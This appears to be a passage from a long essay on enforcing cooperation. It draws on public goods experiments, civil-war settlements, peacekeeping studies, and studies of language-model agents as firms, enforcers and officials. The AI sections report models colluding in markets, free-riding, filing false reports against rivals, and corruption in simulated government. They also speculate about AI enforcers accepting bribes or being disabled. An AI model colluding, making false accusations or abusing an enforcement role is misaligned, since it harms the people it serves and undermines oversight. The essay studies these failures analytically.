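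But people would have to make that agreement while they still had the influence to insist on it. The mandate would also have to guarantee something more useful than a share of income, such as enough land and energy to live on. That would protect people even if prices rose, while a fixed sum of money might not. To remain more than comfortable dependents, humans would also need to keep some control over collective decisions.

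### What evidence would tell these views apart

These views imply different outcomes when a weak party stops being useful. Researchers could set up a simulated economy in which strong AI agents enforce property rules, and gradually reduce the value of what the weaker agents sell. If the strong agents began robbing the weaker ones as soon as trade became unprofitable, that would suggest trade had been protecting them. If the rules held anyway, that would favor Hanson's explanation, provided the agents hadn't learned from human writing that robbing the weak is wrong.

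A second experiment could vary how easily the agents can tell the weak from the strong. Hanson's argument implies that the strong will leave the weak alone when any agent might be robbed next, but Grace's objection implies that a visible label, such as "human", will make robbery more likely even if nothing else changes. The researchers could also let some strong agents lose their strength during the game, to test whether the prospect of becoming weak leads strong agents to support general protections.

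Evidence about gradual disempowerment would come from real economies. The theory would be weakened if the share of income going to workers fell far below 60 percent and governments still did what voters wanted. It would gain support if public services and political rights declined first in the places that needed human workers least. Countries that live mainly on oil revenue already offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. The comparison is limited because AIs that own property might lobby for themselves, which oil can't do.

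## What enforcement has achieved among people and states

Economists have tested on thousands of people whether enforcement makes cooperation last, and political scientists have looked for the same effect in the records of past wars. Much of the laboratory work uses the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. If all four do that, each ends the round with 20 tokens, but if all four contribute everything, each ends with 32.

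### Punishing at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play this game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. When punishment was allowed, players saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Taking away 10 percent of someone's earnings for the round cost 1 token, and taking away all of them cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group. Others joined a new random group every round, so they had almost nothing to gain from punishing a free rider. If everyone had cared only about money, nobody would have punished anyone and the option would have changed nothing.

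| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 |

Among students in fixed groups, 82.5 percent contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, and 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it. In these groups, 89 percent of the sanctions against players who had held something back led them to contribute more in the next round. Many people will evidently pay to punish even when they would earn more by leaving the punishing to others.

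At first the groups lost money, because punishing was expensive for both sides. From the fourth round onward, fixed groups earned more than they did without punishment, and by the last round they earned about 20 percent more.

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to play under sanctions. They divided 84 participants into groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, everyone picked a community with or without sanctions and played with whoever had picked the same one. Only 37 percent chose sanctions at the start, and they earned 39 tokens while the others earned 44. But players could see how both communities were doing, and by the last round 93 percent had chosen sanctions. They were then contributing 19.3 tokens out of 20 and earning 51, compared with 3.2 and 42 in the community without sanctions.

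Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The main results held in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64 percent of people ended up under sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw those under sanctions were not reliably better off. As in the simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, sanctions spread among people who were free to avoid them.

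### When people punish cooperators

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could spend 1 token to take 3 away from another player. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
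|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students punished free riders to a fairly similar degree in every city. The cities differed much more in how often students punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students contributed less in cities where this was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In the deterrence model, fines deter nobody if the innocent are fined as often as the guilty.

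Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. Students who had been punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next, although they could not see who had punished them. Punishment of cooperators was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and people more readily excuse tax evasion, but a comparison of sixteen groups of students can't show whether weak rule of law is the cause.

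Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group worse off. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, one unit of punishment took 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher, so the group lost 4. Each extra token contributed to the project gained the group only 0.6 tokens on balance. One unit of punishment therefore had to raise contributions by almost 7 tokens to make up for the loss. This would take seven rounds if the punishment led someone to give 1 more token in every later round.

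Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, studied when punishment makes groups better off. They recruited 7,100 people and tested 360 versions of the game, in matched pairs with and without punishment. In the first, broader set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second set, which repeated each version several times, the effect varied widely. At one extreme, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, and at the other it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81.

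Alsobay and colleagues found that whether players could talk was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Punishment worked better in longer games only if players could talk, perhaps because they could then agree on what they expected of one another. A punishment's strength relative to its cost had almost no predictive value. The researchers also asked 53 academics to forecast the results, and the average forecast was hardly better than assuming the same outcome every time. This is a reason for some suspicion of confident predictions about AI enforcers.

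### Giving the power to one enforcer

If people misuse the power to punish, a group might do better to give that power to one member. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give one another their power to punish. Punishment failed to stop free riding when everyone kept their own power. When transfers were possible, cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to others who did, and the groups kept cooperating. In another experiment, Fehr and a co-author found that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges chose the sanctions.

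A single enforcer still needs good information. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) describes experiments in which players sometimes received unreliable reports of what others had contributed. With moderate error in the reports, punishment among peers escalated and wasted a lot of money, and much of the punishment fell on cooperators. A single punisher avoided this but did not increase cooperation.

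How an enforcer is chosen also affects cooperation. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) took a version of the game to farmers' cooperatives in Uganda, whose members already did business together. A monitor could punish members for what they contributed. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one at random, and the farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, combined games with observations of 1,541 farmers from 50 communities. They again found that a central authority increased cooperation, and that the size of the increase depended on how the authority came to power. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, punishment by peers has generally worked better than punishment by a central authority, but an elected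 authority can do better than peers.

The groups that most need enforcement may be the least likely to agree to it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people by how cooperative they were and put the uncooperative ones together. Even these groups contributed a lot under fixed rules with heavy fines, but when they could vote on the rules themselves, they failed to build an institution that worked. A treaty among governments that all hope to cheat might fail in the same way, since no higher authority can impose the rules on them.

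### When the enforcer takes bribes

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which players could bribe the leader who had the power to punish them. When bribery was possible, groups provided 25 percent less for the common good. Giving the leader more power then made people contribute less, though it usually makes them contribute more when the leader is honest.

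The earlier prisoner's dilemma suggests why. There, a fine of 2 was enough to deter cheating if it was certain to be imposed. Suppose an official catches every cheat but will accept a bribe instead of collecting the fine. A cheat will pay any bribe up to the amount of the fine. If they settle on half, raising the fine to 4 restores deterrence. But an official who can fine anybody can demand the same payment from honest people, so honesty no longer saves them money. Larger fines make this extortion more profitable. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) accordingly studies corruption together with whether the rules of punishment protect cooperators.

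Muthukrishna and colleagues found that anti-corruption measures, including transparency, worked in some conditions but reduced contributions further when leaders were weak and the shared project had low returns. Nautilus suggests that seeing others pay bribes may persuade people that everyone does it. Publishing an enforcer's decisions may therefore do harm if nobody has the power to correct them.

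Enforcement may be more effective when the enforcer has no stake in the outcome. The review article *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from punishing.

### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. After a war between states, both armies can go home and keep their weapons. Rebels who make peace usually have to disarm and live under the same government as their enemies, after which they cannot enforce the rest of the treaty.

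Like the declining power in the earlier example, rebels should disarm only if they are confident enough that the other side will keep its word. An outside power that promises to defend them can raise that confidence.

The record fits this explanation. Of the 41 civil wars Walter counted between 1940 and 1990, 17 led to formal talks. The parties signed and carried out a settlement in eight of these and went back to war in nine. Talks succeeded whenever an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides had been fighting about, and usually failed without such a promise.

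Walter concludes in *Committing to Peace* that combatants need protection while they demobilize and a guaranteed share of power in the first government afterwards. The protection mainly has to cover the dangerous transition, so a temporary enforcer may be enough. But temporary protection would not help a state whose rival will keep growing after the transition ends.

The evidence for guarantees comes from very few cases. At most eight of the talks both had a guarantee and succeeded, and a method with a 70 percent success rate would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that look likely to last. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about, so it is hard to know how much of the success to credit to them.

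### Whether peacekeepers keep the peace

Studies of peacekeeping face the same difficulty, because the United Nations does not assign peacekeepers to countries at random. Imagine 200 countries that have just ended a civil war. Peace has a 60 percent chance of failing within five years in 100 fragile countries, and a 20 percent chance in the other 100. Peacekeepers would halve the risk in both groups, but the UN sends them mostly to the fragile countries.

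| Countries where peace fails | Fragile peace | Stable peace | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| With peacekeepers | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 26 of 100 |
| Without peacekeepers | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

Comparing fragile countries with other fragile countries, and stable countries with other stable ones, shows the true effect of peacekeepers. The last column alone makes it look as if peacekeepers made almost no difference. If the UN preferred easy cases, that column would instead make peacekeepers look more effective than they are.

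In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna first studied where peacekeepers go, then controlled for conditions that might affect both the decision to send them and the difficulty of keeping the peace. Peace after civil wars lasted longer with peacekeepers present. Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* also controlled for such conditions in wars between states and found a benefit. This method can adjust only for what researchers can measure. If diplomats send missions because they can tell that two leaders are tired of war, some of the effect attributed to peacekeepers is still due to the leaders' weariness.

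*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) estimates how missions affect the chance that a conflict will start, escalate, continue or return, then uses those estimates to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. A simulation is useful because small yearly effects accumulate. If a major conflict has an 80 percent chance of continuing each year, it has a 33 percent chance of lasting five more years. If the yearly chance is 60 percent, the five-year chance falls to 8 percent.

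In the most ambitious simulation, the UN spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, which reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives compared with no peacekeeping, or about one life for every $1.3 million. According to estimates in a summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013 if the UN had given up peacekeeping in 2001. But any errors in the estimates used to build a simulation carry over to its results. If missions tended to arrive when fighting was about to subside anyway, the simulated benefits would be too large.

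It is also hard to isolate the effect of peacekeeping in single cases. The PRIO summary cites Sierra Leone, where violence fell sharply after UN peacekeepers arrived in 1999 and the war ended three years later. But Britain also sent troops there in 2000, so these results can't be credited to the UN mission alone.

Together, the studies provide good evidence that outsiders can help keep a peace both sides have accepted, but much less evidence about whether outsiders could impose one.

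### What an AI enforcer might change

Enforcement worked best in these studies when people accepted the enforcer, when it punished the right people and when nobody could bribe it. An AI could help most with accuracy. It could compare satellite images, shipping records and intercepted messages on a scale no inspection agency could match, and it would not act out of revenge unless its training had made it do so. It could also tell an accused government what it had found and consider the answer before acting. This is promising because communication was important in Alsobay and colleagues' results, although the players there were talking to each other and not to an enforcer. But an AI that misreads one kind of evidence would make the same mistake everywhere.

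An AI would be harder to bribe with money, since it has no family to enrich. The Liberian result suggests designing it so that it gains nothing from punishing anyone. But the people who run it would still want money, and an AI with goals of its own might accept bribes of computing power, freedom or, like Safer-4 in *AI 2027*, resources in space.

Machines might also make a guarantee easier to believe, because a guarantor that risked robots instead of soldiers would have less reason to withdraw. In April 1994, Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda after Rwandan soldiers killed ten of them, and the genocide continued until July.

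Legitimacy depends on the people subject to the rules, so better technology does not make an enforcer legitimate. Governments could choose an AI enforcer together, much as the Ugandan farmers elected a monitor. But none of these experiments tested whether people would defer to a machine they had elected, or whether a country that voted against an AI enforcer would defer to it.

### From small groups to great powers

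The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments earned an average of about $32 for two hours, including a fee for showing up. None of them could lose a home or a country, so the experiments show little about how people behave when obeying a rule might destroy them. The computer also carried out every punishment, and no player could resist it. The experiments therefore did not test whether a penalty can be collected, which is the hardest part of enforcement against a powerful state.

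The peacekeeping studies have a similar gap, because they mostly cover countries that stronger states were willing and able to police. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any mission, so the UN does not send peacekeepers to restrain them against their will. Hegre and colleagues open their summary with Syria, where the Council could not agree on a mission even though hundreds of thousands of people died.

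Enforcement against great powers has been rare, and its results have been mixed. In 1935 the League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions left out oil, and Italy completed its conquest the following May. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal and vetoed action in the Security Council. The United States then refused to support the British pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, and Britain and France pulled out within weeks. The pressure succeeded because Britain needed American money, and no other country had comparable leverage over the United States.

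## What enforcement does in experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI agents, mostly language models that read a description of a game and reply with a move. The enforcer is sometimes another agent and sometimes a program outside the game.

### A program that polices a market

The second *Institutional AI* paper, from January 2026, tests a governance graph in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price of a product falls as its total output rises. Two AI firms make the same two products and can collude by each specializing in a different one.

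Suppose two firms can each make two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each firm's cheaper product is its rival's more expensive one. Each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. If the firms compete in both products, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each earns $1,800, and customers pay $70 instead of about $63. Either firm could then earn another $200 by also making some of its rival's product, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation hurts their customers. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, language models divided a market this way without being told to or being able to communicate.

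Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, police the market in *Institutional AI*. The Oracle checks the public record of quantities and market shares for signs of collusion, such as a firm specializing in one product or both firms changing their output in step. It uses no language model and opens a case when the evidence crosses a fixed threshold. The Controller then applies whatever change of status the public graph allows and records it in a permanent log.

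A firm in good standing first receives a warning. Further evidence of collusion brings fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profits, and finally a suspension during which the firm can't produce. Firms that compete again can earn credits that reduce their fines. In the example above, the lowest fine would be $630. Collusion gains each firm about $356 a round, so the fine outweighs the gain if the firm pays it in at least 57 percent of rounds.

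The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the others. They ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and 90 with the graph. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
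| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Knowing about the sanctions was usually not enough to make firms comply from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

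It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sanctions. The notices that told firms about their legal status also advised them to diversify across products, and no group received this advice without the threat of fines. The Oracle also monitored two of the measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could have learned to satisfy those measures while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16 percent, which suggests that competition increased, but fines may account for part of the fall.

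The enforcer in this experiment also had an easier job than a treaty enforcer, because it had to break up a pact that each firm already had reason to cheat on. A treaty enforcer has to hold a pact together even though its members have reason to cheat.

### When a written rule is enough

A detailed written rule worked much better in Abdullah X's experiment, where it eliminated unauthorized transfers of a confidential file. The rule explained that summarizing or relabeling the file did not lift the restriction, which closed the most tempting loophole. Obeying it also reduced an AI planner's earnings only slightly, since the planner earned 10 by sending the file to the other organization without permission but could still earn 9 by asking for approval.

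A firm in the Cournot market would give up about a fifth of its profits by obeying the ban. It would also have to judge whether it was colluding or just making more of what it made best. Written rules may therefore work for precise obligations that require little sacrifice, but the most important obligations in a peace treaty often require a great deal.

Announcing a limit can also encourage agents to use all of it. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared a pool of computing power, and the system cut any request above 30 units to 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximize everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the limit was secret. When the agents could see the limit, the number rose to 16. It fell to zero when the instructions also told them to request only what they needed. A treaty that caps each country's weapons or data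 centers might similarly lead some countries to build up to the cap.

### Whether AI agents will pay to punish

The Controller didn't have to pay for enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would enforce cooperation at their own expense, adapting the experiment in which people chose between communities with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Agents that chose the community with sanctions could pay 1 token to either take 3 from another member or give that member 1.

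| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the community with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that it would contribute nothing because free riding maximized its own payoff. But reasoning did not always lead to free riding, and the models differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran most models only five times, and o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once.

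The successful groups relied little on punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every AI model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. These groups might have cooperated without sanctions, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have handled a determined cheater. Punishment could also be wasteful. In the single run with high-effort o3-mini, agents earned 37 tokens a round on average, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

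More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), most models' first contributions to a shared project resembled those of people. But the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could compare contributions with and without it. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

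*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that punishment slightly reduced contributions and did not help at any model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge, which is often the reason among people, doesn't seem to be the reason here, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. The paper treats this result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

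At least for the models tested, these results count against a network of AI police in which each member decides whether to punish at its own expense. An outside program such as the Controller avoids the problem. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) sets up both arrangements in a simulated marketplace, one with an adapted governance graph and one where agents can pay to punish.

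### Practice with pointless rules

Agents may get better at enforcement if they have more chances to practice. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) studied "silly rules", which forbid things that do no harm, like an arbitrary dress code. In its simulations, some groups suddenly came to believe, wrongly, that few members would punish violations. Groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse, provided the rules were easy to follow and enforce. Their members saw violations more often, so they soon learned that others were still willing to punish.

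*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Köster and colleagues developed it further in 2022 with agents that gathered berries, some of which were slow-acting poisons. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent, and others earned a reward for punishing a marked agent. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish sooner, which helped them learn to avoid the poisonous ones.

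The reward for punishing removed the usual temptation to leave enforcement to others, so the experiment shows only that practice helps agents that already have a reason to enforce. A treaty could also provide practice through small, frequent obligations, such as weekly reports from data centers. Countries would then see how the enforcer handled a late report before a serious breach occurred.

### Peace through submission

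In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate Hobbes's account of how people escape the state of nature. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each began with a little food and some land, and needed to eat every day. They could farm, trade or rob one another. A victim could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and was supposed to protect it from others.

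In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before there was a sovereign to 4 percent afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 percent, and trade from 13 to 23 percent.

The rules of the simulation produced much of the result. The instructions described Hobbes's bargain to the agents, and the software made submission permanent. The software also prevented subordinates from resisting a superior who robbed them, which by itself would reduce the number of fights. Dai and colleagues compared behavior before and after submission but had no comparison group in which submission was impossible, so some of the change may have come from experience. The result also depended on how GPT-3.5's responses were sampled. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable responses,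 the agents only robbed and resisted, which delayed or prevented the rise of a sovereign.

### Cooperation through fear

An AI responsible for peace might find it easier to manipulate people than to punish them. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a network of 80 agents whose willingness to cooperate rose as they received more persuasive messages. Every ten steps, a program chose one of six campaigns to influence them. The researchers compared a program that only maximized cooperation with two that could not use fear, false claims or very intense campaigns. One of those two also favored gentler campaigns and limited how strongly they affected the agents.

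| Program | Cooperation | Autonomy (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the most cooperation | 87.3% | 0.867 |
| Bans manipulative campaigns | 80.2% | 0.960 |
| Bans them and limits exposure | 77.0% | 0.985 |

The unrestricted program chose fear in all ten campaigns. This is a reason not to judge an enforcer only by how peaceful its subjects are, but it is weak evidence that AI systems will manipulate people. Llama-3.3-70B, the language model that proposed campaigns, consistently suggested moral appeals based on facts. The researchers added the manipulative options, and a simple selection rule picked them.

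The loss of autonomy was also built into de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation rather than observed. One formula lowered the autonomy score whenever agents received more influence, and another made the same influence increase cooperation, so the highest cooperation was bound to come with reduced autonomy.

### Agents that abuse the enforcer

When an enforcer relies on its subjects to report violations, they can use reports to harm one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied AI advertisers competing for attention, chatbots competing for users and fishing companies sharing a lake. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed its target from the game.

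Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. In some runs, these came from a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. This training was unrelated to the simulations, and the researchers instructed the agents to follow the rules. Yet they often filed false reports against rival advertisers and chatbots, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfished left fewer fish for everyone. But when the researchers instead told agents to win the fishing game by any means, false reports removed most of the companies within three rounds.

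Ye and Steinhardt then compared several ways of handling reports. The results below are for the specially trained bad actors. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| How the system treats reports | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small AI model checks each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
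| It also removes anyone whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count for more if the reporter has a good record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Repeated false reports also do growing damage to that record | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing every agent whose report failed the check did worse than chance among the chatbots, because both honest agents and the checker sometimes made mistakes. The last method was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad actor.

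Under this method, a new agent's record is just good enough for its report to trigger a check. At one penalty level in the paper, an agent needs six accurate reports to make up for one false report, and 18 to make up for two. With the simpler record in the fourth row, two accurate reports make up for each false one, so an agent can mix lies with true reports and keep its influence.

The bad agents did not try to fool the AI checker directly, though more capable agents might. Reputation would also be less useful among great powers, because a state might make only a few serious accusations in a decade, while an advertiser may file many reports. A single false accusation by a state could start a war.

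### An enforcer that makes mistakes

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) examines a tribunal that blamed the wrong parties. In a simulated mining town, saboteurs secretly cut a mine's supports at night, and parts of the mine collapsed days later. The tribunal had to determine the cause from physical marks and the inhabitants' beliefs.

The researchers added a rule that when an inspector reported part of the mine as unsafe, the record also had to show its previous condition. If that part had seemed sound the day before, the tribunal looked more closely for tool marks.

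| | Correct verdict | No explanation | Innocent party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

Without the rule, more than half of the verdicts that assigned blame were wrong. An overseer would have had trouble noticing the mistakes. When the researchers corrupted the new records, false blame rose from 4 to 39 of 102 cases, but the tribunal reached just as many verdicts and one indicator of the quality of its evidence improved.

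Another experiment removed the physical evidence. A tribunal that could still consult the inhabitants' beliefs blamed innocent parties in 60 of 102 cases, while one that could not left all 102 unexplained. But adding eyewitnesses to the crime led to 16 more correct identifications of the saboteur and no false ones. An AI enforcer would need to distinguish direct evidence from rumor and be willing to reach no verdict.

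The tribunal and the inhabitants in these experiments were fixed programs, so the results don't show how often a language model would make such mistakes. In separate experiments, Marsden and colleagues replaced the inhabitants with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The town's official ledger checked each action against the state of the simulated world and rejected every invalid action. All 2,581 of the model's claims to have finished a job were true, so the experiments didn't test whether the ledger would reject false claims.

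### Officials that abuse their power

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI agents government positions, such as running a treasury or a parliament. They compared three simplified systems of government, which they called communist, socialist and federal, though none was meant to represent a real country. Another AI model checked the transcripts for abuses such as trading favors.

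| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of runs with at least one clear case of corruption. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government usually matters more than the choice of model, and credit the socialist version's shared authority and collective oversight. But the three systems differed in several ways and, judging by the percentages, each combination had only about ten runs, so the experiment can't establish which feature helped.

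They also suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any system of government, but their results offer little support for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than the small Qwen models and was the least corrupt, and the larger of the two Qwen models shown here did slightly better than the smaller one. The study measured only whether officials broke the rules, so it doesn't show how their corruption would affect the behavior of those they governed.

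### What the agents could not do

As in the experiments with people, none of these agents could overthrow the enforcer, so the results don't show whether an enforcer could punish a powerful state or AI. In the Cournot market, the Controller deducted fines automatically and set a suspended firm's production to zero. A firm couldn't hide its output, refuse to pay or attack the Oracle. Marsden and colleagues say they did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the institution.

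The researchers also wrote the rules. Before running the main Cournot market experiment, they tried several versions of the graph and discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion. This is a sensible way to design an institution, but rival states would have to agree on the rules, and each would push for the version that suited it best.

Some experiments give agents more political power. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game, so agents can compete for authority over the group. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models serve as legislature, court and enforcer, and the legislature can change the law in response to lawsuits. The framework can also simulate biased or secretive enforcement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others and includes cases where agents mislead one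 another. But in all three, the researchers' software still determines what each office can do.

A more demanding experiment would let agents pay to disable the enforcer. In the earlier market example, two firms with 30 rounds left would gain about $21,000 between them if they could shut down the Oracle and divide the market. Researchers could vary the price of shutting down the Oracle and see when the firms paid it instead of obeying the rules.

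## When the enforcer errs, is captured or cannot be removed

An enforcer that nobody can shut down is useful only while it works properly. It might punish innocent parties by mistake, or one of the parties might gain control of it. The strength that allowed it to deter cheating would then make it hard to correct.

### More false accusations than true ones

Suppose an enforcer monitors a million acts, of which 100 are breaches. It catches 99 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the innocent acts. It will make 99 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones, because there are so many more innocent acts than breaches. Only about 9 percent of its accusations will be correct. For 90 percent to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent act in about 91,000.

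Monitoring fewer acts can reduce false accusations. If the enforcer could pick out 1,000 suspicious acts that included all 100 breaches, the same detector would make 99 correct accusations and about one false one.

False punishment also weakens the reason to comply. The effect is small if the enforcer fines each act separately, since obeying still cuts the chance of a fine from 99 percent to 0.1 percent. It is much larger if one guilty verdict brings a penalty that can be imposed only once, such as expelling a state from the treaty or destroying all its data centers. A state that performs enough monitored acts will probably suffer that penalty even if it never cheats, so cheating adds little to the risk.

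| Monitored acts | Chance of expulsion if the state never cheats | Chance if it cheats once | Cost of expulsion needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99% | 1.01 times the gain |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.6% | 2.7 times the gain |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.99% | 150 times the gain |

A second check would remove most of these mistakes if it were independent of the first. A reviewer with the same accuracy would confirm 98 of the 99 correct accusations and only about one of the 1,000 false ones. But a reviewer that relied on the same faulty data might confirm nearly all the false accusations.

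In the spring of 2026, a false accusation may have brought the United States and China close to a confrontation. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells a CNN report, based on anonymous sources, about an American military analyst who asked a chatbot what a Chinese ship was carrying. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

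The military has not commented on the story. If it is accurate, part of the danger was that officials received a chatbot's guess in a document that looked like any other intelligence report. An enforcer that accused a great power would need to show where each piece of its evidence came from.

### The strike at Minab

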